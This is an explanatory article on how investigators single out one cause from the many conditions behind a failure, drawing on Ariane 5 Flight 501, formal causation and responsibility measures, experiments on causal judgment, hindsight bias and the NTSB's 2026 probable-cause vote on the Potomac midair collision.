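# Attributing Multi-Factor Failures to a Single Cause, and Post-Incident Analysis of AI Systems

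## What investigators mean by a cause

Post-incident analysis is the work of establishing what happened in an incident, why, and what should change. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or came close to causing it. Accident boards, hospitals, software companies, vehicle regulators and courts each do this work under their own rules, and developers of AI systems now do it too. Serious failures usually need several conditions at once, but the people who report on them often name one condition as the cause, a choice known as causal selection. A single-cause account is an explanation that names one condition and leaves the others out or in the background.

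The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is a good case for learning the vocabulary, because the experts who disagreed about its cause all used the same published facts.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the new European launcher Ariane 5 veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence of its maiden flight, Flight 501. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) put the loss at 1.9 billion French francs (about 370 million US dollars) and the delay to the programme at one year. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed an Inquiry Board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which reported its findings in July in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

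The rocket carried two identical inertial reference systems, units that measured its attitude and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside as a backup. The main on-board computer used the active unit's data to steer the engine nozzles. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the backup unit's processor stopped. The active unit's processor stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, and the unit began to transmit a diagnostic bit pattern instead of flight data. The main computer treated the pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket's angle to the airflow passed 20 degrees, aerodynamic loads tore the boosters away, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

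Both processors had stopped on an arithmetic error. The software was converting a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. Such an integer can hold nothing above 32,767, and the value was larger. Tracing the events back from there, the Board found these conditions behind the loss:

- The conversion had no protection against a number that was too large. Engineers had identified seven variables that carried this risk and protected four. They were trying to keep the processor's workload under 80%, and they had reasoned, wrongly in the case of the horizontal bias, that the other three would stay within limits.
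- The code came from Ariane 4, whose trajectory did keep the horizontal bias within limits. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster.
- The function that needed the number had no purpose after lift-off. It aligned the unit on the ground. On Ariane 4 it ran on for some 40 seconds of flight so that a late hold in the countdown would not force a new alignment of 45 minutes or more, a feature that launch crews had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it.
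- The backup unit ran the same software, so it failed on the same number.
- The specification required the processor to shut down after any exception, meaning any error that the software detects as it runs.
- Nobody had tested the unit with the Ariane 5 trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the unit's specification, and in 1992 the programme dropped a plan to include the real units in simulations of the complete flight.

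If any one of these had been absent, the rocket would probably have flown on. This reasoning is the but-for test, which counts a condition as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. American lawyers use the test to establish one part of causation. *Actual Causation*, a chapter of a torts textbook, treats that part as the strictly logical one, separate from any question of who should pay.

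The result of the but-for test depends on how the investigator describes the failure. The main computer's misinterpretation of the diagnostic pattern was a but-for cause of the break-up, because the rocket would not have broken up at 39 seconds if the computer had ignored the pattern. It was not a but-for cause of losing the mission, because Lions judged that loss inevitable once both units had stopped. The test also requires judgments about events that never took place, and some of those judgments are firmer than others. The Board wrote that a ground test with simulated flight signals "would" have exposed the fault, but only that including the units in the full simulations "could" have. It is even harder to judge whether a backup unit with different software would have prevented the failure, because a second team working from a specification that omitted the trajectory and demanded a shutdown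 might have made the same mistake.

### The dispute over the cause

Commentators named different single causes based on the Board's findings. In its headline, *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error*, SIAM News attributed the failure to arithmetic. In *Ariane 5: Who Dunnit?*, Nuseibeh (1997) collected the explanations he had heard from software specialists and found that they depended on the specialist's field.

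| Who | Cause named | What they thought would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | A mishandled number conversion | Better programming practice |
| Designers | A design that provided only for random hardware failures | Exception handling that did not halt working units |
| Requirements engineers | Poor analysis of changed requirements | Tracing every function to a current requirement |
| Test engineers | Inadequate testing and review | A test with the Ariane 5 flight sequence and trajectory |
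| Project managers | Ineffective development processes | Outside reviewers and closer cooperation between partners |

Nuseibeh thought all five explanations were valid and added a sixth, poor risk management. He thought the engineers were right to leave the conversion unprotected when they made that decision, but that it became wrong when the requirements changed and nobody reviewed it. He also repeated a colleague's remark that the people offering these explanations were researchers, and that practitioners were much less keen to accept the blame.

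Every row of the table is a but-for claim, or something close to one (the managers promised only better odds of finding the fault). These claims are compatible, but each speaker also asserted that the disaster was *clearly* the result of their own item, and those assertions cannot be true together.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, tried to identify a single cause by elimination and settled on what they called a "reuse specification error", meaning that engineers had reused a module whose code nowhere stated the limit on its input. They cleared management because the project had followed careful procedures, and the programming language, Ada, because it offered a way to catch the exception. They declined to call the unprotected conversion a design error because the analysis behind it had been correct for Ariane 4. They ruled out an implementation error because a programmer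 who has shown that a condition cannot arise is entitled to skip the check. They also ruled out inadequate testing because testing can never cover everything.

Their remedy was design by contract, a method in which programmers write into each module the conditions its input must satisfy and the results it guarantees. Eiffel, a language Meyer designed, has this built in. They proposed a precondition, `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`, and argued that any competent quality team would have checked each use of the module against it. They thought the method would probably have prevented the crash. Tom DeMarco, a well-known writer on software projects, went further in a reader's letter, saying that almost no other defence was likely to have caught the fault.

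Ken Garlington replied in *Critique of "Put it in the contract: The lessons of Ariane"* (1997), asking whether contracts would have been sufficient to avoid the loss and whether they were necessary. For contracts to be sufficient, somebody had to write the precondition correctly, and even the published example was wrong. It took an integer as its input, but the overflow occurred in the conversion from floating point, before any such check would have run. It also set no lower limit, so a large negative number would have passed. Reviewers then had to compare the limit with the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the partners had deliberately kept out of the specification. Garlington argued that contracts were not necessary, because an integrated test would have exposed the fault without any change to the code.

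This last point is the most damaging, and unlike DeMarco's letter, it is supported by the Board's findings. But it shows only that contracts were not the sole way to prevent the loss, not that the missing test was *the* cause. Meyer (1997) protested on Usenet, in *Re: Critique of Ariane 5 paper (finally!)*, that he had never claimed a unique remedy, and that once somebody has found a bug, it is usually easy to think of many methods that could have found it. That is true, but it weakens the elimination argument in his own article. If many measures could each have stopped the failure, the absence of each passes the but-for test, and ruling out a few of them cannot leave a single cause.

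Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, disputed the Board's verdict. He accepted its sequence of events but denied that the "real causes" were software errors. He attributed the failure to system engineering, the earlier stage at which engineers turn a client's needs into complete specifications for each module. In his account, nobody had explicitly listed horizontal velocity as a variable that the software shares with the outside world, and this omission led to a fault in dimensioning, the step that sets such things as the size of data structures. He argued that programmers cannot be expected to guess a specification they never received, and that it was inappropriate to blame the software engineers. He added that nobody could blame the system engineers either, since rigorous methods for their work had only recently appeared. Investigators can therefore identify a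 cause without blaming anyone, though they often do both.

Le Lann recommended a proof-based method of the kind his own project had developed, much as Jézéquel and Meyer recommended contracts. An interest in the remedy helps explain why competent people who read the same few pages stopped at different points in the same chain of causes, though it does not make a diagnosis wrong.

### The names for causes

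Investigators have several terms for marking a condition's place in a failure.

*Proximate cause* has two meanings. In engineering, it is the cause closest to the failure, as in the NASA training slides *Learning From NASA Mishaps*. In this sense, the proximate cause of flight 501's break-up was the full deflection of the nozzles. In law, it is a cause close enough to the harm to carry liability. USLegal's *Proximate Cause Law and Legal Definition* gives both "direct cause" and "first cause" as synonyms, so the legal meaning does not depend on closeness in time. A court hearing a claim over the scientific experiments lost on board would have looked for someone's act or omission, not the nozzle deflection. One candidate is the partners' agreement to leave out the trajectory data.

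A *root cause* is an underlying cause whose removal should prevent recurrence. The NASA slides warn that investigators often identify the part or person that failed and stop there, leaving the underlying causes to produce similar mishaps. On Flight 501, for example, patching only the horizontal bias conversion would have left two other risky conversions unprotected and the shutdown rule in force. Lions attributed that rule to a habit of designing only for random hardware failures, which a healthy spare can cover, and of presuming software correct until shown to be faulty. That habit is a strong candidate for the root cause, though there may be more than one. NASA's procedures for mishap investigation (2000) told investigators to determine "dominant and contributing root causes".

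The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopts a formal statement of *probable cause* at the end of an investigation. The European inquiry into the Ariane failure did not use the term, but its report has a close counterpart, a short passage headed "Cause of the failure". In that passage, the inquiry board attributed the failure to the complete loss of guidance and attitude information, and that loss to specification and design errors in the software.

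A *contributing factor* is a condition that helped produce the failure, or made it more likely or worse, and that investigators list separately from the main cause. The Board used almost this phrase for the project's review process, in which nobody had fully analysed the limits of the alignment software or noticed that the tests could not reveal them.

A *latent condition* is a weakness present before the incident that does harm only when it combines with other conditions. The unprotected conversion was one, and it flew on Ariane 4 without causing this failure because that rocket's early trajectory could not produce a large enough number.

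These terms overlap, and the choice among them depends partly on what the investigator wants to know. The unprotected conversion was a latent condition while only Ariane 4 carried it, a but-for cause on 4 June 1996, and one of the "primary technical causes" in the Board's analysis.

### Necessary, and only jointly sufficient

Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, generalised this pattern in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He argued that complex systems have many layers of defence, so a single fault rarely causes a catastrophe. Catastrophes happen when small, apparently harmless failures combine. Each failure is necessary for the accident, but only the combination is sufficient. Cook concluded that naming a "root cause" after an accident is "fundamentally wrong", and that the practice reflects a social need to blame something specific rather than a technical understanding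 of failure.

Software engineers applied the idea to website outages. *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*, a post on the blog Kitchen Soap, argued that people look for a single root cause because it promises a single thing to fix. A reader said he kept hearing the objection at work that if one thing had been done, the outage would not have happened, so that thing was the root cause. He answered that a single action that would have prevented a disaster is not the same as a single cause of it, a distinction that would have helped in the 1997 Ariane debate.

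Flight 501 fits the first half of Cook's claim well, allowing for the doubts about the backup software and the simulations, but it fits badly with his argument that remedies aimed at the end of the chain achieve little. Cook reasoned that the mix of latent failures in a system changes constantly, so an identical accident is already extremely unlikely. That may be true in a hospital, but software given the same input does the same thing again. When the Board's investigators ran simulations with the trajectory of flight 501, the inertial units failed in the same way. A second Ariane 5 with the same code on a similar path would very likely have been lost. Whatever else was wrong with the programme, somebody had to repair particular defects before the next launch, and the Board's first recommendation was to switch the alignment function off immediately after lift-off.

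When several conditions were each necessary for a failure, the but-for test cannot choose among them, because every condition passes and the test does not rank them. It doesn't follow that every choice among them is arbitrary. This limit of the test is one reason theorists have proposed formal measures of degrees of responsibility. The same problem arises in law. The criminal-law textbook section *Proximate Cause (or "Legal Cause")* presents the but-for test as a way of identifying candidates, from which a court must then select the proximate cause. The pool of candidates is so wide that it includes Adam's bite of the apple. Courts have found the selection difficult. *Proximate Cause Explained*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, recounts how one court borrowed a test from the Harvard professor Joseph Beale but declined to apply it as Beale had in a nearly identical example.

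The Ariane Board chose a cause without explaining its choice. Lions wrote in the Board's analysis that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", but the formal statement of cause does not mention that decision separately. It attributes the loss to errors in the software specification and design, then describes the inadequate tests and reviews in a separate paragraph without calling them causes. These factors would all pass the but-for test, so singling out one as *the* cause requires some other criterion.

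## How one condition is picked out from many

John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that people have "philosophically speaking, no right" to reserve the name for one of them (quoted in Hitchcock and Knobe 2009, *Cause and Norm*). David Lewis's 1973 paper on causation began a long tradition of defining causes by what would have happened without them. Lewis called the habits by which people single out one cause "principles of invidious discrimination" and declined to discuss them.

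Other researchers have tried to refine the logic so that it ranks conditions as well as listing them. Their measures can distinguish an indispensable condition from one that had a substitute. But when a failure needed all of its conditions, the measures rank them equally, and choosing one requires a criterion from outside the logic.

### Actual causation

Philosophers use the term *actual causation* when one particular event causes another, as opposed to general claims such as that smoking causes cancer. The simplest account is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when an outcome had more support than it needed. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates this with an election. If Mr B beats Mr G by 6 votes to 5, every vote for Mr B is a cause, because he would have lost if that voter had switched.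 If he wins 11–0, the test counts no vote as a cause, even though the eleven voters elected him, because he would still have won 10–1 if any one of them had switched.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by specifying that a condition can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some other facts were changed. If five of the eleven voters had switched sides, Mr B would have won 6–5, and each of his remaining votes would have decided the election. Any of the eleven votes could be one of those six, so all eleven are causes.

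This permission needs a limit, which Chockler and Halpern explain with an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Her throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. It is a cause under the new definition, because the outcome depends on her throw if Billy does not throw. The same reasoning seems to make Billy's throw a cause too. The definition rules this out by requiring the dependence to hold even when other facts along the way are reset to their actual values. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle does not break even if Billy throws, so his throw is not a cause.

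The answer depends on the model. In a cruder model, with variables for the two throws but none for which rock hit the bottle, both children are causes. Halpern and Pearl accept in *Causes and Explanations* that every causal claim holds only relative to a model, and they think people should argue about which model represents the world better. For an accident investigator, that argument begins with which conditions to include.

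The details of the definition are also unsettled. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential accounts of causation, but mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on them. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) revised the 2001 definition for a second time, partly to handle counterexamples.

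### Degree of responsibility and Shapley shares

Chockler and Halpern turned the definition into a measure. The *degree of responsibility* of a cause is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In the 6–5 election, k is 0, so each majority voter has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five others must switch first, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

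The measure works the same way for failures. Suppose a tank overflows if its inlet valve sticks open (A) and either the alarm is dead (B) or the operator is away (C). All three conditions were present when it overflowed. A working valve would have prevented the overflow by itself, so A has degree 1. A working alarm would have prevented it only with one other change, the operator being present, so B has degree 1/2. C has degree 1/2 for the same reason. Under the but-for test alone, neither B nor C would count as a cause.

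A different measure, the *Shapley value*, comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) describes it as a participant's average contribution over every order in which the participants could arrive. For the tank, the three conditions can be added in six orders, and each condition's share is the fraction of orders in which it completes the failure. A completes it in four orders, whenever it comes second or third. B completes it only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The shares are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

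The Banzhaf index, also from game theory, ignores the order of the conditions. For each condition, it is the fraction of the four possible combinations of the other two in which adding that condition turns a safe outcome into a failure.

| Measure | A: valve stuck | B: alarm dead | C: operator away | Each condition, if the failure needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | passes | fails | fails | passes |
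| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All the measures rank the valve first, but by different margins. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019), a database paper that examines both game-theoretic measures, favours Shapley's but concedes that nobody has yet established why one measure should be used rather than another. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), the specific values may mean nothing on their own but still rank events by causal relevance. An investigator who reported that the valve was "67% responsible" would claim more than the arithmetic supports. Shapley shares add up to 1, as a jury's percentages do, but they don't reflect any judgment of anyone's conduct.

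One weakness of the degree of responsibility is that it depends only on the smallest set of changes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) applies a version of it to three players, who all score 1/2 even though one belongs to both of the smallest groups responsible for the outcome and the other two belong to only one each. Similarly, in a voting example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a voter with a single vote has degree 1/2 even if another voter controls 1,000 votes and may split them.

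Now suppose the plant's engineers improve the tank so that the alarm closes a second valve automatically and the operator also watches a gauge. Either safeguard alone can stop an overflow, so an overflow requires all three conditions. Removing any one of them would have prevented it, so each has degree 1. Each also completes the failure in two of the six orders, so the measures don't distinguish between them. Flight 501 was close to this pattern.

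The tie is correct, because any one repair would have been enough. Chockler and Halpern suggest that designers can use the degree of responsibility before anything goes wrong, to check that no single component has a high degree of responsibility for an outcome they care about. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) adds that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. But people must also rely on something else, since they readily choose between conditions that tie.

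### Abnormal conditions

A fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a spark, but people call the spark the cause and the oxygen a background condition. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law*, proposed that such judgments depend on what is normal. People pick the spark because it is less usual than oxygen, which is nearly always present. If a fire started in a workshop that deliberately excludes oxygen, people would probably call the oxygen the cause.

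Psychologists and philosophers have since tested the idea with short stories in which two conditions are both necessary. In one experiment that Hitchcock and Knobe describe, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, and professors also take them although they aren't allowed to. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Each participant rated one of two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement that Professor Smith caused the problem averaged 5.2 and the statement that the assistant caused it averaged 2.8, although both have a degree of responsibility of 1.

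Hitchcock and Knobe tried to rule out the possibility that participants were only blaming the professor when they called the professor the cause. They gave a questionnaire to 3,422 people, including 327 who said they were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. One story had a good outcome, so there was nothing to blame anybody for. A patient could receive a drug only if both a pharmacist and a doctor signed the request. The pharmacist signed properly, the doctor signed against hospital policy, and the patient recovered. People rated the doctor's decision as the cause at 3.9 and the pharmacist's at 2.5. Another story involved only a machine, which short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery together. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. The red wire scored 4.9 and the black wire 2.7. The trained philosophers showed the same pattern in both stories.

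The wire story is the better evidence, because nobody blames a wire and the average rating was on the "agree" side of the scale. In the drug story, the doctor's rating of 3.9 was just below the midpoint of 4, so people on average slightly disagreed that he had caused the recovery. They disagreed more strongly that the pharmacist had.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, proposed that these effects arise because people judge a cause by imagining alternatives to what happened, and imagine normal alternatives more often than strange ones. If a condition was abnormal, they mostly imagine its absence and consider whether the outcome would still have happened. The model predicted a previously unreported effect, named "abnormal deflation" in the paper. When either of two conditions would have been enough alone, a condition should seem *less* of a cause if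 it broke a norm, because people imagine its absence and the outcome still happens. Two studies found this effect. The preference for abnormal conditions therefore applies when a failure needed the conditions jointly, and it can reverse when one condition could have replaced another.

When two actions are both necessary for an outcome and one breaks a rule, people judge the other to be less of a cause than if both had followed the rules. Researchers call this *causal supersession*. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, a study with 1,008 participants, confirmed two further predictions of the sampling model about such cases. If investigators judge as these participants did, finding one violation will make every compliant condition seem less important, even though each was just as necessary.

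None of this proves that causation itself depends on norms. In *Norms in Actual Causation*, McDonald examines the main reasons for thinking it does and argues that the experiments fit better with the view that norms affect only people's judgments of causation. The participants also read stories of a few lines that supplied every relevant fact, so a professional with months of evidence might judge differently.

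### What someone can change

In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued that people pick out as the cause the condition they can change. He imagined a car that skids on a bend and overturns. For the driver, the cause is cornering too fast. For the county surveyor it is the road surface, and for the manufacturer it is the car's design. The software specialists who attributed the Ariane loss to failings in their own fields chose in much the same way.

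Collingwood's principle explains why competent people disagree, but it does not settle which of them should act. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, gave an economic answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He proposed that the person who caused a harm is the one who could have avoided it at the least cost. Holding that person liable gives them a reason to pay for the cheapest prevention. Hitchcock and Knobe consider their own account similar, though it uses norms instead of costs.

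"Cause and Norm" (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) argues that naming a cause picks out a condition worth changing, and that abnormal conditions are usually the better targets. A student who failed a test would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second fact is useful to her. Repairs that remove something unusual tend to work in future cases too, whereas repairs that compensate for it may suit only the case at hand. If the abnormal condition is also wrong, correcting it is an improvement in itself. In a machine or an organisation, restoring the intended arrangement is also less likely to disrupt something else. An electrician who moves a misplaced red wire back can follow the original design, but one who moves the correctly placed black wire instead has to understand how the whole machine works.

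This argument assumes that the normal arrangement is sound. In the Ariane programme, the Board traced the shutdown rule to an established habit of designing for random hardware failures. Someone looking for a departure from normal practice could easily have missed the rule, because the normal practice was the weakness. People also disagree about norms. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which opponents of abortion and supporters of abortion rights reached different causal judgments about the same acts. They claim only that ordinary selection generally points towards good interventions, and accept that it sometimes misses the best one.

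### Where the search stops

Every condition has conditions of its own, so an investigator who traces causes backwards has to decide when to stop. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen argued that the causes identified after an accident depend on a pragmatic "stop-rule". In a 1990 paper on human error, he wrote that the search usually ends when the information runs out, when it reaches a familiar abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation, or when it reaches something the investigator knows how to fix. Abnormality and control thus help determine where the investigator stops looking, as well as which of the known conditions is called the cause. Budgets and deadlines can also end a search. An article from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, warns that many factors can constrain an investigation even when those in charge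 promise "to leave no stone unturned".

The manuals that investigators follow also shape what they find. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared eight accident investigation manuals. All eight used what the researchers called complex linear models, in which several lines of events and conditions lead towards the accident, and they generally sorted factors into human, technical, organisational and informational ones. The researchers concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, as the title says. They added that "what you find is what you fix", because the identified causes typically became the specific problems to repair. A comparison of manuals shows what investigators are told to look for, but not what they would have found with a different manual.

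A death in a Swedish university hospital came closer to a test. In October 2010 a patient was recovering from heart-valve surgery in a thoracic intensive care unit. The unit was running short of beds, so doctors moved the patient to the cardiology intensive care unit, whose staff provided the care while the thoracic unit kept formal medical supervision. Staff connected a monitor for irregular heart rhythms. During the night a nurse found the patient lifeless. Three bodies with different duties then investigated:

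- The hospital wanted to know how to prevent a recurrence. Its team of five staff took 4 months and wrote 14 pages.
- The National Board of Health and Welfare, the regulator, asked whether the hospital had met its legal obligations. It took 24 months and wrote 18 pages.
- The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, which mostly deals with transport and industrial accidents, also looked for ways to prevent a recurrence, but could address recommendations only to regulators. It took 33 months and wrote 81 pages.

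Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017), in *One event, three investigations*, expected that such different bodies might construct different causes. They coded each cause in the three reports by its distance from the death in time and in organisational level, from the ward up to national politics. All three investigations had explained the death by deviations from a norm that occurred close to the patient and to the moment of death.

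Wrigstad and colleagues attribute the agreement between separate teams to shared assumptions, though such agreement would normally count in favour of the teams' answer. They start from the premise that investigators choose causes rather than discover them, and a content analysis of three reports on one death cannot settle which reading is right. It does show that a different mandate and eight times as much time did not lead investigators to look any further from the bedside for causes. The result also resembles those of the vignette experiments, but it comes from professionals investigating a real death.

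### Knowing the outcome

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from *blame*, which they define as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what that person believed beforehand. In a firing squad of ten marksmen, one has live bullets and nobody knows which. The one who fires them has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. An investigator who wants to judge the people involved must therefore also reconstruct what they could have known before the outcome, which is difficult because the investigator already knows the outcome.

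In 1975, Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's judgments of how likely it was, in three experiments that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage, while each of four other groups also read a final sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had happened. Fischhoff ran six versions with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who were told that an outcome had occurred rated it more likely than students who read only the passage, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one version, the estimate for a British victory was 33.8% among students who read only the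 passage and 57.2% among those told that the British had won.

The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. This result is more troubling for causal selection than the shift in probabilities, because the reported ending changed which facts the students considered important.

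Some of this could be reasonable learning, since an outcome that occurred may have been more likely than it had seemed, and Fischhoff acknowledged that nobody can state the correct probability of a unique event. His second experiment addresses most of this concern. He gave 80 students an outcome and asked them to respond as they would have without knowing it. In 13 of 16 cases they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than uninformed students had, and the average gap, 9.2 points, was not significantly smaller than in the first experiment. In the third experiment, 94 students tried to predict the answers of others who did not know the outcome, and those who had been given an outcome made much the same mistake.

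FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science group's atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures among later attempts to repeat the work. Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues, who reported one of the failures in 2025, concluded that the 1975 experiment has low replicability. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and the 10.8-point figure may not hold generally.

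Fischhoff suggested that reasoning back from a known outcome may be like solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost. Accident investigators usually work backwards like this. The warning an operator missed is obvious to them, but they may not see the other signals that competed with it at the time.

### When selection is legitimate

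Mill is right to object to anyone who claims that the chosen condition produced the failure alone. His objection is much weaker against an investigator who says what purpose the choice serves. An investigator who writes "Of the conditions necessary for this overflow, we will fix the valve first, because we can do it today" is giving a reason for a recommendation, and the alarm and the operator remain in the account. Similarly, Hitchcock and Knobe agree with Mill that a description of how events depended on one another should treat all the conditions equally, but they think the further step of naming a cause would be pointless if it did not single out some conditions over others.

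Two people can name different causes without contradicting each other if each states a purpose. The manager of the improved tank might choose the valve to restart production. A designer planning the next plant might choose the alarm, if the same model is due to go into fifty other tanks, and a disciplinary panel would look at why the operator was away. Other people can check these choices by asking whether the valve repair will last, whether the alarms in the other tanks share the defect, and whether the operator had permission to leave. Without a stated purpose, "the cause was the operator's absence" gives them nothing comparable to check, because the but-for test would confirm the valve or the alarm just as readily.

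## How accident boards decide what to call the cause

A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 1131, requires the NTSB, the US transport accident board, to establish the "facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of every civil aviation accident in the United States and of certain accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and water. The statute does not define probable cause or specify how to select it from the conditions that were necessary for the accident. The Board's members decide by voting on the wording.

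In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board voted on the probable cause of the deadliest US air disaster since 2001. On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter flying south along the Potomac River in Washington collided with American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

### From the wreckage to the vote

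Under its party system, the NTSB begins an investigation by inviting manufacturers, operators, unions and government agencies to supply technical experts, who work in groups under the Board's staff. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers. According to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026), an account written for the pilots' union, the Washington investigation had 13 groups, covering subjects such as air traffic control, aircraft systems and human performance. The parties know the equipment and procedures better than outsiders, but they have the most to lose from the result.

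The groups first assemble a factual record. In Washington it included data from both aircraft's recorders, radar data, interviews and tests of similar helicopters. The recordings showed that the helicopter crew did not hear everything the controller said. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the crew that the jet was "circling" to runway 33, but poor radio reception kept them from hearing that word. About 20 seconds before the collision, he told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key part of the instruction.

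Staff then analyse the record and draw numbered findings from it. Homendy (2026), the Board's chair, described one such argument in her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. A controller handling both airplanes and helicopters said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident, when he had about ten aircraft. About 90 seconds before the collision he had twelve, so he was probably overwhelmed again. With a second controller on the helicopters, he would have had seven. The staff concluded in Finding 16 that combining the two positions had increased his workload and harmed his performance.

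Many findings rule out possible causes. The tower had fewer staff than its target, but according to finding 11, enough people were present to separate the two positions if the supervisor had chosen to. Investigators also ruled out a factor that the press had treated as established. The day before the vote, *NTSB investigators will detail causes of the midair collision over Washington, DC* (Funk, 2026) said the Army had contributed to the collision by turning off a system that would have broadcast the helicopter's position more clearly. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), investigators found that the transponder was switched on but wrongly configured. The missing broadcast was a real defect, but it failed the but-for test because the jet had no equipment to receive the broadcast and the controller would have learned nothing new from it.

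The members then debate the staff's draft in public and vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. Only three took part in the Washington vote because the government had dismissed one member and another had recused himself over benefits from American Airlines (The Air Current, 2026).

News reports disagree about how many recommendations they approved. An early version of AVweb's *NTSB*, a story on the meeting, gave 48 new ones, and AVweb later corrected this to 50. The final report also gives 50:

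- 33 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the air traffic system
- 8 to the Army
- 5 to a military board on aviation policy
- 2 to the Department of Transportation
- 1 to that department's inspector general
- 1 to RTCA, a technical standards body

The Board had already sent the FAA two urgent recommendations in March 2025, so the investigation produced 52 in all.

### The order of the Washington statement

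The adopted statement is long and has several grades of cause. In it, "visual separation" means a pilot agrees to keep clear of another aircraft by watching it.

| Place in the statement | Condition | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | Putting a helicopter route close to a runway approach, not reviewing routes and data, not acting on recommendations | FAA |
| Probable cause | Relying too much on visual separation to keep traffic moving | The air traffic system |
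| "Also causal" | Failing to apply visual separation effectively | Helicopter crew |
| "Additional causal factors" | Losing track of the situation under a high workload, with no process for assessing risks as they arose | Tower team |
| "Also causal" | Not making pilots aware of altimeter errors, so that the crew flew above the maximum altitude | Army |
| Contributing | Limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft | None named |
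| Contributing | An unsustainable arrival rate, rising traffic and airline scheduling | None named |
| Contributing | An incomplete safety management system | Army |
| Contributing | Not carrying out earlier NTSB recommendations or following its own safety system | FAA |
| Contributing | Little sharing and analysis of safety data | FAA, operators and others |

The but-for test does not explain where the Board drew the line between causal and contributing. Investigators simulated the accident with a newer collision-avoidance system, modified to give alerts at lower altitudes. The jet's crew would have received an instruction to manoeuvre, and the risk of a collision fell by more than 90%. There is a strong case for calling the limits of the alerting systems causal, yet the Board listed them as contributing. It listed the altimeter error as causal, although a helicopter at the permitted 200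 feet would have been only 78 feet below the point of impact.

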